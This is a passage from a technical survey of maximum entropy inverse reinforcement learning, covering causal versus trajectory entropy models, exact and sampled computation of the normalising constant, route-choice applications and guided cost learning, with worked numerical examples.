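and its solution is exactly p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ))/Z(θ). If q = 1 for every trajectory, KL(p ‖ q) is minus the entropy and the original problem returns. The dual is again maximum likelihood. Two divergences are now in play: KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model is from the reference distribution, and the analyst minimises it over p, whereas the forward KL measures how far the data are from the model, and the analyst minimises it over θ. For linear rewards both lead to the same distribution.

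The proof also covers the method in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Boularias, Kober and Peters designed for demonstrations that cover only a small part of a large state space. They estimate the quantities it needs from samples. Its model differs from the maximum entropy model only in the baseline policy in its reference distribution. If all trajectories have the same length, a baseline that chooses uniformly among the actions makes no difference, because it multiplies every q by the same number. If the lengths differ, each extra choice lowers q. On the three paths from A to B, a uniform baseline gives the same split of 50, 25 and 25 per cent that Ziebart and colleagues objected to.

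Levine (2018) notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that one can move any preference among actions out of the baseline and into the reward. Two analysts with different baselines and sufficiently flexible rewards will then predict the same behaviour but report different rewards. If their rewards have only a few features, their predictions may differ too. Anyone who wants to use an inferred reward elsewhere therefore needs to know which baseline it was inferred with.

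The reference can also be the system's passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves when the agent does nothing. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method by Dvijotham and Todorov in which the agent is penalised for the KL divergence between the transitions it brings about and these passive dynamics. The method infers the value of each state instead of a reward, which avoids solving the planning problem repeatedly, but Osa and colleagues point out that these values are harder to reuse when the dynamics change.

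### Maximum causal entropy

Snoswell and colleagues' derivation removes the heuristic step, but it still searches over all distributions, including those that no policy could produce. For the gamble, the trajectory model gives weights of e ≈ 2.718 to the safe payment, ½e² ≈ 3.695 to a win and ½ to a loss. Dividing by their sum, 6.913, gives a probability of 0.607 for betting, and under the model a bet wins 88 per cent of the time, although the coin is fair.

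The divergence from q penalises such luck but does not rule it out. Raising the chance of winning a bet from 50 to 88 per cent increases the expected reward by 0.762 and the divergence by only 0.328, so the model includes the shift. Levine describes the underlying assumption as partial control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, remove that control. They keep the dynamics fixed, search only over policies, and count only the randomness of the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far:

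H(actions ‖ states) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. The distinction matters even if the dynamics are fixed. Suppose a player can choose whether to bet on a coin toss, and all rewards are zero. A player who maximises the entropy of whole trajectories bets two times in three, because the coin toss adds randomness, while one who maximises causal entropy bets half the time.

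The analyst maximises the causal entropy subject to the same feature constraints, and the multipliers again become reward weights. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations, which one solves backwards from the last step:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)
V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over actions
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and continuing from there. V is the soft value function, the value of a state to an agent that earns reward plus the entropy of its choices. The ordinary Bellman equations for optimal behaviour use the maximum of Q instead of the logarithm. The logarithm is the ln Z of a single choice and, as before, equals the highest attainable sum of expected value and entropy. For instance, two actions that each have a Q of 1 give a soft value of 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.693, of which 1 is expected value and 0.693 is entropy.

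The soft value also prevents label bias. A turn that leads to two equally good paths has a soft value ln 2 higher than a turn that leads to one, so it receives two thirds of the probability and each path receives one third. Osa and colleagues note that Rust, working in economics, reached the same equations by assuming that the agent has reasons the observer can't see.

The trajectory model satisfies the same equations with one change, which Levine derives:

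Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln Σ P(s′|s,a) exp V(s′)

A single very good outcome can dominate this sum even if it is unlikely. If each action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the two models are the same. Gleave and Toyer prove that in this case the normalising constant is the exponential of the starting state's soft value.

For the gamble, the causal value of betting is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as the safe payment. The trajectory model's value is ln(½e² + ½) ≈ 1.434.

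| | Safe | Win | Loss | Chance of betting | Wins per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over coins tossed in advance | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Trajectory model | 0.393 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 0.607 | 0.881 |
| Causal model | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Gleave and Toyer use a similar example in which the bad outcome has a reward of −100. If losing the gamble has that same reward, the trajectory model still gives betting a probability of 0.576, because it can reduce the probability of losing to almost zero. Under the causal model, a bet has an expected reward of −49, and the probability of betting is about 2 in 10²².

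Levine derives the causal policy in another way, which connects the two models. With the dynamics fixed, the soft Bellman policy minimises KL(policy ‖ p_θ), the reinforcement learning objective from the previous section. In the gamble, this policy has a value of 1.693, which is 0.240 below ln Z (1.933) because the policy has to accept the true odds.

Some demonstrators do like risk, so one might defend the trajectory model as a description of them. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) notes that its objective also follows from a risk-seeking utility function. But the trajectory model also implies that the demonstrator wins 88 per cent of fair bets, which a taste for risk doesn't explain. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) makes the attitude to risk an explicit parameter, κ. In terms of rewards, the future value of an action becomes (1/κ)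 ln E[exp(κV)], where a positive κ means risk-seeking, a negative κ means risk-averse, and κ near zero gives the causal model's plain average. With this form, an analyst can model a taste for risk without changing the odds of the coin.

### Inferring the prize

The same difference distorts inferred rewards. Suppose a player takes the safe payment half the time, bets and wins a quarter of the time, and bets and loses a quarter of the time. The observer knows that the safe payment is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0, and wants to infer the value w of the prize.

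Under the causal model, betting half the time means both actions have the same value, so w/2 = 1 and w = 2. This is correct, and the model reproduces the data exactly.

Under the trajectory model, the likelihood is highest when the predicted share of wins equals the observed quarter:

½eʷ / (e + ½ + ½eʷ) = ¼, so eʷ ≈ 2.146 and w ≈ 0.76.

To predict the right amount of betting, the trajectory model would need a prize of w ≈ 1.49, but it would then predict that 82 per cent of bets win. The data contain far more losses than that, so the fit lowers the prize until the overall share of wins is right, which reduces the predicted chance of betting to 37 per cent. A planner given this reward would value the bet at 0.38 and always refuse it, although the player was indifferent.

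Making the reward more flexible does not help. If the observer also has to infer the value of a loss, the trajectory model fits the data perfectly by setting the values of both outcomes to 1, which implies that the player doesn't care whether the bet wins. The causal model requires only that the two values average 1, so a prize of 2 with a loss of 0 and a prize of 102 with a loss of −100 fit equally well. These choices can't narrow the values further, because the player never chooses between winning and losing.

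Small samples need care even under the causal model. Suppose that 100 rounds contain 50 safe payments, 30 wins and 20 losses. To match the observed share of wins, the modelled player must bet 60 per cent of the time, which raises the inferred prize to 2.81, although the extra wins were luck. Maximising the likelihood of the choices still gives 2. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two calculations agree when the transitions in the data follow the true dynamics, but a finite sample follows them only approximately. Computing the demonstrator's average features from the observed choices and the known odds corrects the problem.

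These differences matter little in deterministic or nearly deterministic tasks. To test whether they matter elsewhere, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a chase in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each attempted move succeeds with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. They fitted a causal model and a model with the trajectory model's optimistic values to five recordings of 40 steps, then tested both on another recording. The causal model predicted actions consistently better across six versions of the game. The simulated agents planned optimally over randomly chosen horizons, so neither model had the advantage of having generated the data.

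Later work on related problems has also switched to causal entropy. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) infer the constraints a demonstrator obeys, such as areas to avoid, and use causal entropy to extend earlier methods from deterministic to random dynamics.

### Where the two approaches coincide

The duality depends on a fixed list of features. If the reward is a neural network, an analyst can still maximise the likelihood, but Gleave and Toyer point out that feature matching no longer justifies doing so, although the method seems to work well in practice. The gradient is zero when the average of ∇R_θ is the same for the data and the model, but ∇R_θ changes with θ. The analyst therefore does not choose in advance which averages will match at the end of training, and matching them does not guarantee equal reward.

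Missing data cause a different problem. When a robot loses sight of the person it is learning from, it can't average all the demonstrated features because some were never recorded. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) shows that the estimated averages then depend on the model being learned, so its method alternates between estimating the missing features and refitting the model.

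| | Forward-KL fitting of the trajectory model | Maximum entropy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dynamics | Can shift the odds in the agent's favour | The causal version keeps the true odds | Same with deterministic dynamics, different otherwise |
| Reference distribution | Any q | Plain entropy implies q = 1; the KL version allows any q | Same if both use the same q |
| Divergence | KL(data ‖ p_θ), minimised over θ | KL(p ‖ q), minimised over p with matched features | Same solution for linear rewards |
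| Non-linear rewards | Likelihood still applies | No fixed features to match | The duality fails |
| Latent variables | Sums over the full trajectories that fit each recording | Feature averages depend on the model | The duality for complete data does not apply |

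## Computing the normalising constant exactly

The normalising constant has one term for every trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps has 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible action sequences. A computer that adds a billion terms per second would need 18 minutes to compute Z(θ) for one candidate reward, or more than 36 years with 30 steps. The 10⁴⁷⁰ short texts counted earlier are too many for any computer to list.

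Z is still easy to compute in small problems, because many trajectories pass through the same states. Under the Markov property, what can happen after a state does not depend on how the agent got there. A program can therefore add up the contributions to Z from all the trajectories that reach a state and carry the total forward as if it came from a single trajectory. On a grid of 16 squares with four moves and no randomness, this takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiplications per step, or about 1,300 for 20 steps. This technique is called dynamic programming, and *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) notes that the first applications of the maximum entropy model used it to compute Z exactly.

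### Forward and backward messages

The algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues makes two passes over the states. The forward message α_t(s) is the total of q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) over all partial trajectories that are in state s at step t. It starts as the probability of each starting state, α₁(s) = I(s), and each step follows from the one before:

α_{t+1}(s′) = Σ α_t(s) · P(s′|s,a) · exp(r(s,a)), summing over s and a

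The backward message β_t(s) is the corresponding total over all ways of continuing from s at step t to the end:

β_t(s) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · exp(r(s,a)) · β_{t+1}(s′), summing over a and s′

With discounting, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1).

Suppose a driver can go from home to work by way of a bridge, a market or both. It is 1 km from home to the bridge, 2 km from home to the market, 1 km from the bridge to the market, 3 km from the bridge to work and 1 km from the market to work. Let each kilometre cost ln 2 ≈ 0.693 units of reward, so that every kilometre halves exp(R). The forward messages are

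| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Market | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Work (arrivals) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |

For example, drivers arrive at work at step 3 either from the bridge, which contributes 0.5 × 1/8, or from the market, which contributes 0.25 × 1/2. Adding up the arrivals at every step gives Z = 0.3125. Summing over the three possible trips, which are 4, 3 and 3 km long, gives the same total, 1/16 + 1/8 + 1/8.

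The backward messages start from the last step. A driver who arrives early waits at work at no cost.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Market | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entry for home at step 1 is Z again, which is a useful check on the program. Multiplying the two messages for a state at step t gives the total for all trajectories that pass through it at that step, so the probability of being there is α_t(s) β_t(s)/Z. For the bridge this is 0.5 × 0.375/0.3125 = 0.6. The market has a probability of 0.4 at step 2 and 0.4 at step 3, so the driver passes it on 80 per cent of trips. To get the probability of taking a road, we multiply the forward message at its start by the road's own factor and the backward message at its end, then divide by Z. For the road from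 the bridge to the market this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.3125 = 0.4.

These probabilities are enough to compute the gradient. Weighting each road's length by its probability and summing gives an average trip of 3.2 km under the model. If the demonstrated trips average 3.5 km, the gradient with respect to the cost per kilometre is −3.5 + 3.2 = −0.3, so the cost should fall.

Because each choice here has only one possible outcome, ln β is the soft value function from the previous section. Transport researchers use the same recursion in a model called recursive logit, in which a driver picks one road at a time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that when we multiply the probabilities of the successive choices, the soft values of the intermediate junctions cancel, leaving exp(reward of the trip − soft value of the start). The trip over the bridge and past the market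 therefore has probability exp(−2.079 + 1.163) = 0.4.

### Different lengths and very small numbers

Letting the early driver wait at work is a simple case of what Snoswell and colleagues call the padding trick. Their basic algorithm computes a separate set of backward messages for every possible trajectory length, so its running time grows as |S|²|A|L², where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and L the longest trajectory length. The improved version adds an extra state with zero reward, which a trajectory enters when it ends and never leaves. Every trajectory then has length L, so one set of backward messages is enough and the running time grows as |S|²|A|L. Padding doesn't change Z or the visit probabilities. In timing tests on small grids, it made the program about 10 times faster with 16 squares and about 100 times faster with 64.

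Snoswell and colleagues also allow a trajectory to end in any state, since a recording can stop at any point. In the example, Z would then be the sum of the whole forward table, 2.3125, and staying at home would be the most likely trajectory, with a probability of 0.43. An analyst who knows that every trip ends at work should therefore leave unfinished trips out of the sum.

Long trajectories create a numerical problem. A standard floating-point number cannot represent exp(−800), so a program that adds the weights of two trips with rewards of −800 and −801 gets zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Large positive rewards cause overflow in the same way. The solution is to store logarithms and take out the largest term before exponentiating:

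ln Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + ln Σ exp(xᵢ − c), where c is the largest xᵢ

For the two trips this gives −800 + ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ −799.69.

### Does exactness improve the reward?

Snoswell and colleagues wrote their algorithm after finding that the one Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, and its 2010 revision, only approximate the visit probabilities. Ziebart confirmed this to them. The forward pass in both versions uses the environment's true transition probabilities, whereas the trajectory model shifts these towards states with high rewards. Snoswell and colleagues prove the discrepancy using an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. If there are two states, with rewards of 0 and 1, the older algorithms give each a probability of one half at every step, but the trajectory model gives the state with reward 1 a probability of 73 per cent.

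The true value is one half, since the agent in this environment controls nothing, and the causal model would also predict one half. The older algorithms are wrong only as calculations for the trajectory model. But maximising that model's likelihood requires the gradient of the likelihood, which the older algorithms don't compute.

To measure the consequences, Snoswell and colleagues used the inverse learning error, which Choi and Kim proposed in 2011:

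ILE = Σ |v*(s) − v_L(s)|, summing over all states s

Here v*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for the true reward, and v_L(s) is its value, also measured by the true reward, under the best policy for the learned reward. Comparing policies avoids penalising a learned reward that looks different from the true reward but is equivalent to it. For instance, a learned reward that is twice the true reward has an error of zero.

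In the commute from the first section, suppose the learned reward leads to a policy of taking the back streets and, in a jam, staying put. From home the trip takes 30 minutes instead of an average of 23, and from a jam it takes 45 instead of 30, so the error is 7 + 15 = 22. The error includes the full 15 minutes for the jam, although a driver on the back streets never meets one. It also depends on the number of states and the scale of the true reward, so it can't be compared across tasks.

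FrozenLake is a standard test in which an agent must cross a four-by-four grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. Snoswell and colleagues generated 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy, inferred a reward with each algorithm, and repeated this 50 times. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
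| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.78 |
| Published in 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| Revised in 2010 | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

The exact algorithm's error was less than a tenth of the others', and its rewards fitted the demonstrations much better. More demonstrations lowered its error on this task and two others, a 500-state taxi problem and a 10-state chain.

On FrozenLake, though, the error never reached zero. Because of the ice, even the optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes, so the demonstrations include falls. When Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful episodes, the error dropped to 0.0 ± 0.0. The cause is probably the same as in the previous section's gamble. Under the trajectory model, a skilled agent should also be lucky, so bad luck counts as evidence that the agent did not value the goal much. Discarding the failures makes the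 data fit that assumption. This remedy works only when the observer can tell success from failure, which already requires some knowledge of the goal.

### Taxis in Porto

Snoswell and colleagues then applied the algorithm to GPS records from 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal. They matched the records to a road map, treating its 292,604 road segments as states and its 594,933 turns as actions, and removed trips that were very short, went in circles or left the area. This left 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. The reward had 14 weights, each setting the penalty per metre for roads with a particular number of lanes, road type, speed limit or toll status. Fitting one model took about 8 hours on a 24-core workstation, and evaluating it took about 60 hours.

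The exact model's predicted routes overlapped most with the taxis' actual routes and matched their features best. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than choosing the shortest route, and about as badly as using random weights. This is surprising because turns on a road map are deterministic, so the algorithm's error in handling transition probabilities can't be the cause. Its assumption that all demonstrations have the same length may explain more of the failure, since the Porto trips varied from a few segments to hundreds. The 2008 algorithm did better in Pittsburgh, where it considered only reasonably good routes.

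### Networks with loops

A maximum length keeps Z finite. Many route models set no maximum, and since road networks contain loops, the number of possible trips is then infinite. Suppose the 1 km road between the bridge and the market also runs the other way, so the driver can go back and forth any number of times. The backward messages no longer depend on the step, and they satisfy two equations:

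β(bridge) = 1/8 + ½ β(market)
β(market) = 1/2 + ½ β(bridge)

The solution is β(bridge) = 0.5 and β(market) = 0.75, which gives Z = ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.4375. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) notes that the values in recursive logit solve a linear system like this one, but that a variant with different amounts of noise on different roads needs an iterative procedure.

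With more loops, the sum Z can become infinite. On a large grid with four ways out of every junction, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by about four. If each step lowers the total reward by less than about ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, and the sum diverges. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves the general condition, using a matrix that contains exp(r) for every road between junctions other than the destination. The loss is finite when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. During training, the researchers saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and they had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to avoid them.

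The standard method for fitting recursive logit has an inner loop that recomputes the values after every change to the reward, and a run can fail when that calculation diverges. In *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, Tran, Mai and Ha (2025) remove the inner loop by searching for the reward weights and the values V(s) at the same time. Requiring V(s) = ln Σ exp(r + V(s′)) at every junction would make the problem non-convex, so they require only that V(s) be at least as large as the right-hand side. Lowering the value of the starting point raises the likelihood, so the values satisfy the equation at the optimum. When the reward is a weighted sum, the problem is convex and standard solvers can handle it. In their tests, this approach matched the accuracy of the standard method without its failed runs, and was often about ten times faster on networks of moderate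 size. Larger networks first have to be trimmed of roads that hardly affect the likelihood.

### How far exact methods stretch

The Google Maps study worked with a road graph of 200 million states. Solving a linear system directly was faster only on graphs of up to about 10,000 junctions, so the researchers used a nearly exact method. It includes all paths for the first H steps, then assumes that the driver follows the single best path, which a fast route-finding algorithm can compute. With H = 10, training was 70 per cent faster than with the full maximum entropy calculation, and the routes were slightly better. In the nine test cities, the method's best driving model matched a user's entire route 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.1 per cent for the full calculation. The researchers suggest that people may also weigh up all the nearby options and only approximate the rest. The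 final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

Exact computation remains practical on small problems, and some methods need the value of Z as well as its gradient. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses 20 demonstrations from two kinds of traveller, one preferring grass and the other rocks, to infer which squares of a grid are off limits. Closing a square removes every trajectory through it, which lowers Z and raises the probability of the trajectories that remain. In the example with the bridge, if the data contain only direct trips past the market, each trip has a probability of 0.4, and closing the bridge raises it to 1. The method closes squares one at a time until the gain in likelihood falls below a threshold. It found the water that neither traveller could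 enter, but it also closed some ordinary squares that neither had visited. The likelihood alone can't prevent such mistakes, because closing an unvisited square never lowers it.

Rewards and rules that depend on history are harder to handle because the current state no longer contains all the relevant information. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, give the example of a driver with a limited battery who reaches a junction where one road to the destination uses little energy and the other uses a lot. A driver who took a direct route to the junction can use either road, but one who made a detour has enough charge only for the first. Adding the energy used so far to the state restores the Markov property. If every road uses some energy, this also guarantees a unique solution, since no driver can circle for ever. However, it increases the number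 of states. Tracking the minutes used on trips of up to an hour, for example, would turn Porto's 292,604 states into about 17.6 million.

This remedy is generally infeasible for text. If the reward were a sum of scores for adjacent pairs of tokens (words or word fragments), the state would be just the last token, and a forward pass over 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which is feasible. But a reward for a correct or polite answer depends on the whole text, and so do the probabilities of a language model used as the reference distribution. The state is then everything written so far, so different texts never share a state and cannot be merged.

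The number of states also explodes when continuous states are discretised. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. Z has a closed formula when the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is a suitable quadratic function, but few tasks are that simple. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes Z as the main computational challenge of the maximum entropy approach.

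Both passes also multiply by P(s′|s,a) at every step, so the observer must know the dynamics. For a driver, a road map provides the dynamics if we ignore traffic. For a robot handling soft objects, the observer may have only a simulator or the robot itself, which can produce trajectories but not their probabilities.

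## Estimating the normalising constant from samples

A robot or simulator that can only produce trajectories still provides enough information to estimate Z. The technique is importance sampling. The observer draws trajectories from a distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and weights each one to correct for the difference between the proposal and the trajectory model. Let μ(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by μ(τ) gives

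Z(θ) = Σ μ(τ) · w(τ), where w(τ) = q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) / μ(τ)

This is the average weight of a trajectory drawn from the proposal. The average weight of N samples, written Ẑ, is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every trajectory that the model does. (Many papers write q for the proposal, which is not the same thing as the reference distribution.)

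If the proposal is a policy running in the real environment, μ(τ) and q(τ) contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel. When q comes from the dynamics alone, the weight is exp(R_θ(τ)) divided by the product of the policy's action probabilities, so the observer doesn't need to know the dynamics. The weighted samples still estimate the trajectory model, which overstates the probability of lucky outcomes, because those outcomes get larger weights.

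The same weights estimate the gradient:

∇ℓ(θ) ≈ E_data[∇R_θ(τ)] − Σ w̄ᵢ ∇R_θ(τᵢ), where w̄ᵢ = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

The w̄ᵢ are called self-normalised weights. They add up to one, and any constant factor in q or μ cancels. Dividing one estimate by another introduces a small bias, which disappears as N grows.

In the three-route example, the true gradient is zero at θ = 0.834. Suppose four draws from a uniform proposal give routes 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their weights, exp(−θ × length) divided by 1/3, are 1.303, 0.566, 0.566 and 0.246. The average weight is 0.670, which is the estimate of Z; the true value is 0.705. The self-normalised weights are 0.486, 0.211, 0.211 and 0.092, which give an average length of 1.606 instead of 1.5. The estimated gradient is −1.5 + 1.606 = +0.106, so an optimiser would move θ slightly past its best value.

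### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste samples. The effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

is roughly the number of draws from the model itself that would be equally informative. It equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The four draws above have an effective sample size of 3.0. Over many draws, the uniform proposal's effective sample size is about 72 per cent of N.

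That loss is small, but it compounds with the length of the trajectory. Suppose a trip has 20 legs and the driver faces the same three routes on each. The weight of the trip is the product of 20 weights, and the effective share of the samples falls to 0.717²⁰, or about 1 in 770. With 100 legs it is about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴. In any sample of realistic size, a few trajectories then have almost all the weight, so the gradient estimate depends on which ones were drawn.

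The effective sample size can be high even when the proposal is poor, because the weights contain no information about trajectories that the proposal never produces. For example, if a proposal only ever takes route 1, every weight is 0.434 and the effective sample size is N, but Ẑ is 0.434 instead of 0.705.

### Why the log-likelihood looks too good

The likelihood contains ln Z. If Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, ln Ẑ is too low on average, because the logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an overestimate of the same size.

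With one uniform draw in the three-route example, Ẑ is equally likely to be 1.303, 0.566 or 0.246. These values average 0.705, which equals Z, but their logarithms average −0.570, whereas the true ln Z is −0.350. Since ℓ subtracts ln Z, the average log-likelihood appears to be −0.682 instead of −0.901. No model can fit these data that well, because the highest possible value is minus their entropy, −0.898.

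The gap of 0.220 is the divergence of the uniform proposal from the model. For one draw from any proposal,

E[ln w(τ)] = ln Z(θ) − KL(μ ‖ p_θ)

The bias also affects the inferred reward. With one draw per step, the objective is on average −1.5θ − (ln 3 − 2θ) = 0.5θ − 1.099, which increases with θ and has no maximum. With two draws per step there is still no maximum, but with three there is. With ten, the bias at θ = 0.834 is only about 0.02. Long trajectories need far more samples. On the 20-leg trip, the estimate of ln Z from a single draw is too low by 4.4 on average.

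### A fixed proposal

The ideal proposal is the trajectory model itself, because every weight then equals Z and one draw gives its exact value. But computing those weights requires the model's probabilities, which contain Z, so in practice the analyst has to use a proposal that approximates the model.

The simplest choice is to sample trajectories from a fixed policy. Boularias and colleagues do this with a sampling policy that can differ from the baseline policy in their reference distribution. Each trajectory's importance weight is exp(R_θ(τ)) times the ratio of its action probabilities under the baseline policy to those under the sampling policy. If the two policies are the same, the weight is just exp(R_θ(τ)). Because the number of demonstrations is limited, their method also lets the model's average features differ from the demonstrations' by small margins εᵢ. In the dual problem, these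 margins become a penalty εᵢ|θᵢ| on each reward weight.

The method was tested on a 50-by-50 grid where moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time, using 10 demonstrations of 100 steps. With only 10 uniformly sampled trajectories, it recovered a reward similar to the true one. A maximum entropy method that first had to learn the transition probabilities from samples failed to recover the high reward at the goal. Ten samples can hardly give an accurate estimate of the normalising constant Z for 100-step trajectories, so a rough gradient was probably enough for this task.

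A second test used ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The reward was learned from 10 recorded human throws and 1,000 sampled trajectories, and a policy trained on it succeeded 100 per cent of the time in simulation. The task was easier than this result suggests, because the reward's 290 features included whether the ball was in the cup, and the policy search started from other human throws, altered just enough to miss.

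### Local variations of the demonstrations

Good behaviour is rare among random trajectories, so other methods sample near the demonstrations, for instance by adding noise to the recorded actions. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, developed an early method of this type for continuous states. It requires the cost of each control to be inversely related to its noise.

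Some of these methods leave out the importance weights. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) shows that the likelihood estimate is then inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true value as samples are added. Averaging exp(R_θ) without dividing by μ estimates Σ μ(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)), the normalising constant of a different model, whose reference distribution is the proposal. If the three-route proposal has the same route shares as the data, the unweighted fit therefore gives θ = 0, as it did when the reference distribution had those shares.

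Even with correct weights, local samples contain little information about distant alternatives. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, argue that such samples may lack the failures that show what a demonstrator avoids. For example, if every sample goes around an obstacle, the estimate includes no evidence that driving into it should have a low reward.

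### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues retrain the proposal as the reward changes. A policy that maximises the current reward plus entropy also minimises KL(policy ‖ p_θ), which is the one-draw bias in ln Ẑ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy on the robot or in a simulator and add the new trajectories to the stored samples.
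3. Take small random batches of demonstrations and stored samples, add the demonstrations to the samples, and update the reward with the weighted gradient. Repeat this several times.
4. Improve the policy for the new reward, limiting how far it can move from the previous policy.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end keep both the reward and the policy.

Classical methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning improves the policy only a little each time, because the importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch.

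The stored samples come from several versions of the policy, so the denominator of each weight is the average of the probabilities that those versions assign to the trajectory. Step 3 adds the demonstrations because, without them, a flexible reward function can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without raising Ẑ. Finn and colleagues report that this often made the objective unbounded. They also had to estimate the demonstrations' probabilities, which they did by fitting a Gaussian distribution. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* considers using the current model p_θ instead. With equal shares of demonstrations and policy samples, the denominator is then at least ½p_θ(τ), so no weight can exceed 2Z. This version is also equivalent to training a generative adversarial network, as the next section explains.

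Finn and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated point mass with a known distribution of trajectories. The learned distribution's divergence from the true one, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the demonstrations' true probabilities and 273 with the Gaussian estimate of them. The learned trajectories had about the right mean but varied far too much without importance weights, and they did not vary without the entropy term.

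In 2016, few methods could learn a neural network reward on a real robot with unknown dynamics. Finn and colleagues used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and guided its arm by hand to record 20 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In the first, the robot had to place a plate in a dish rack. A cost function they wrote by hand had made it move so forcefully that a plate cracked. In the second, it had to locate a cup with a camera and pour almonds into it, and was scored on the share that landed inside.

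| Method | Plate | Almonds |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy method, fixed proposal | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy from training | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the final reward | 100% | 34% |

The last row matters most for reward inference because most of the success at pouring depended on the policy trained alongside the reward. A reward that fully described pouring would let a new policy learn the task from scratch. Finn and colleagues conclude that rewards for complex movements tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. They also added two penalties to the objective, one for abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory and one for demonstrations that did not make steady progress. The second penalty assumes that the task is to reach a goal.

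### A Gaussian around each demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid sampling altogether. If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the list of actions u determine the trajectory, and Z is an integral of exp(R(u)) over all possible actions. Their method, the Laplace approximation, replaces R near the demonstrated actions with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature. The integral then becomes a Gaussian integral, which has a closed formula:

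ln p(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π

Here g contains the first derivatives of the total reward at the demonstration, H contains the second derivatives, d is the number of action variables, and |−H| is the determinant of −H. The likelihood is high when the demonstration is near a peak of the reward (small g) and the peak is sharp (large −H).

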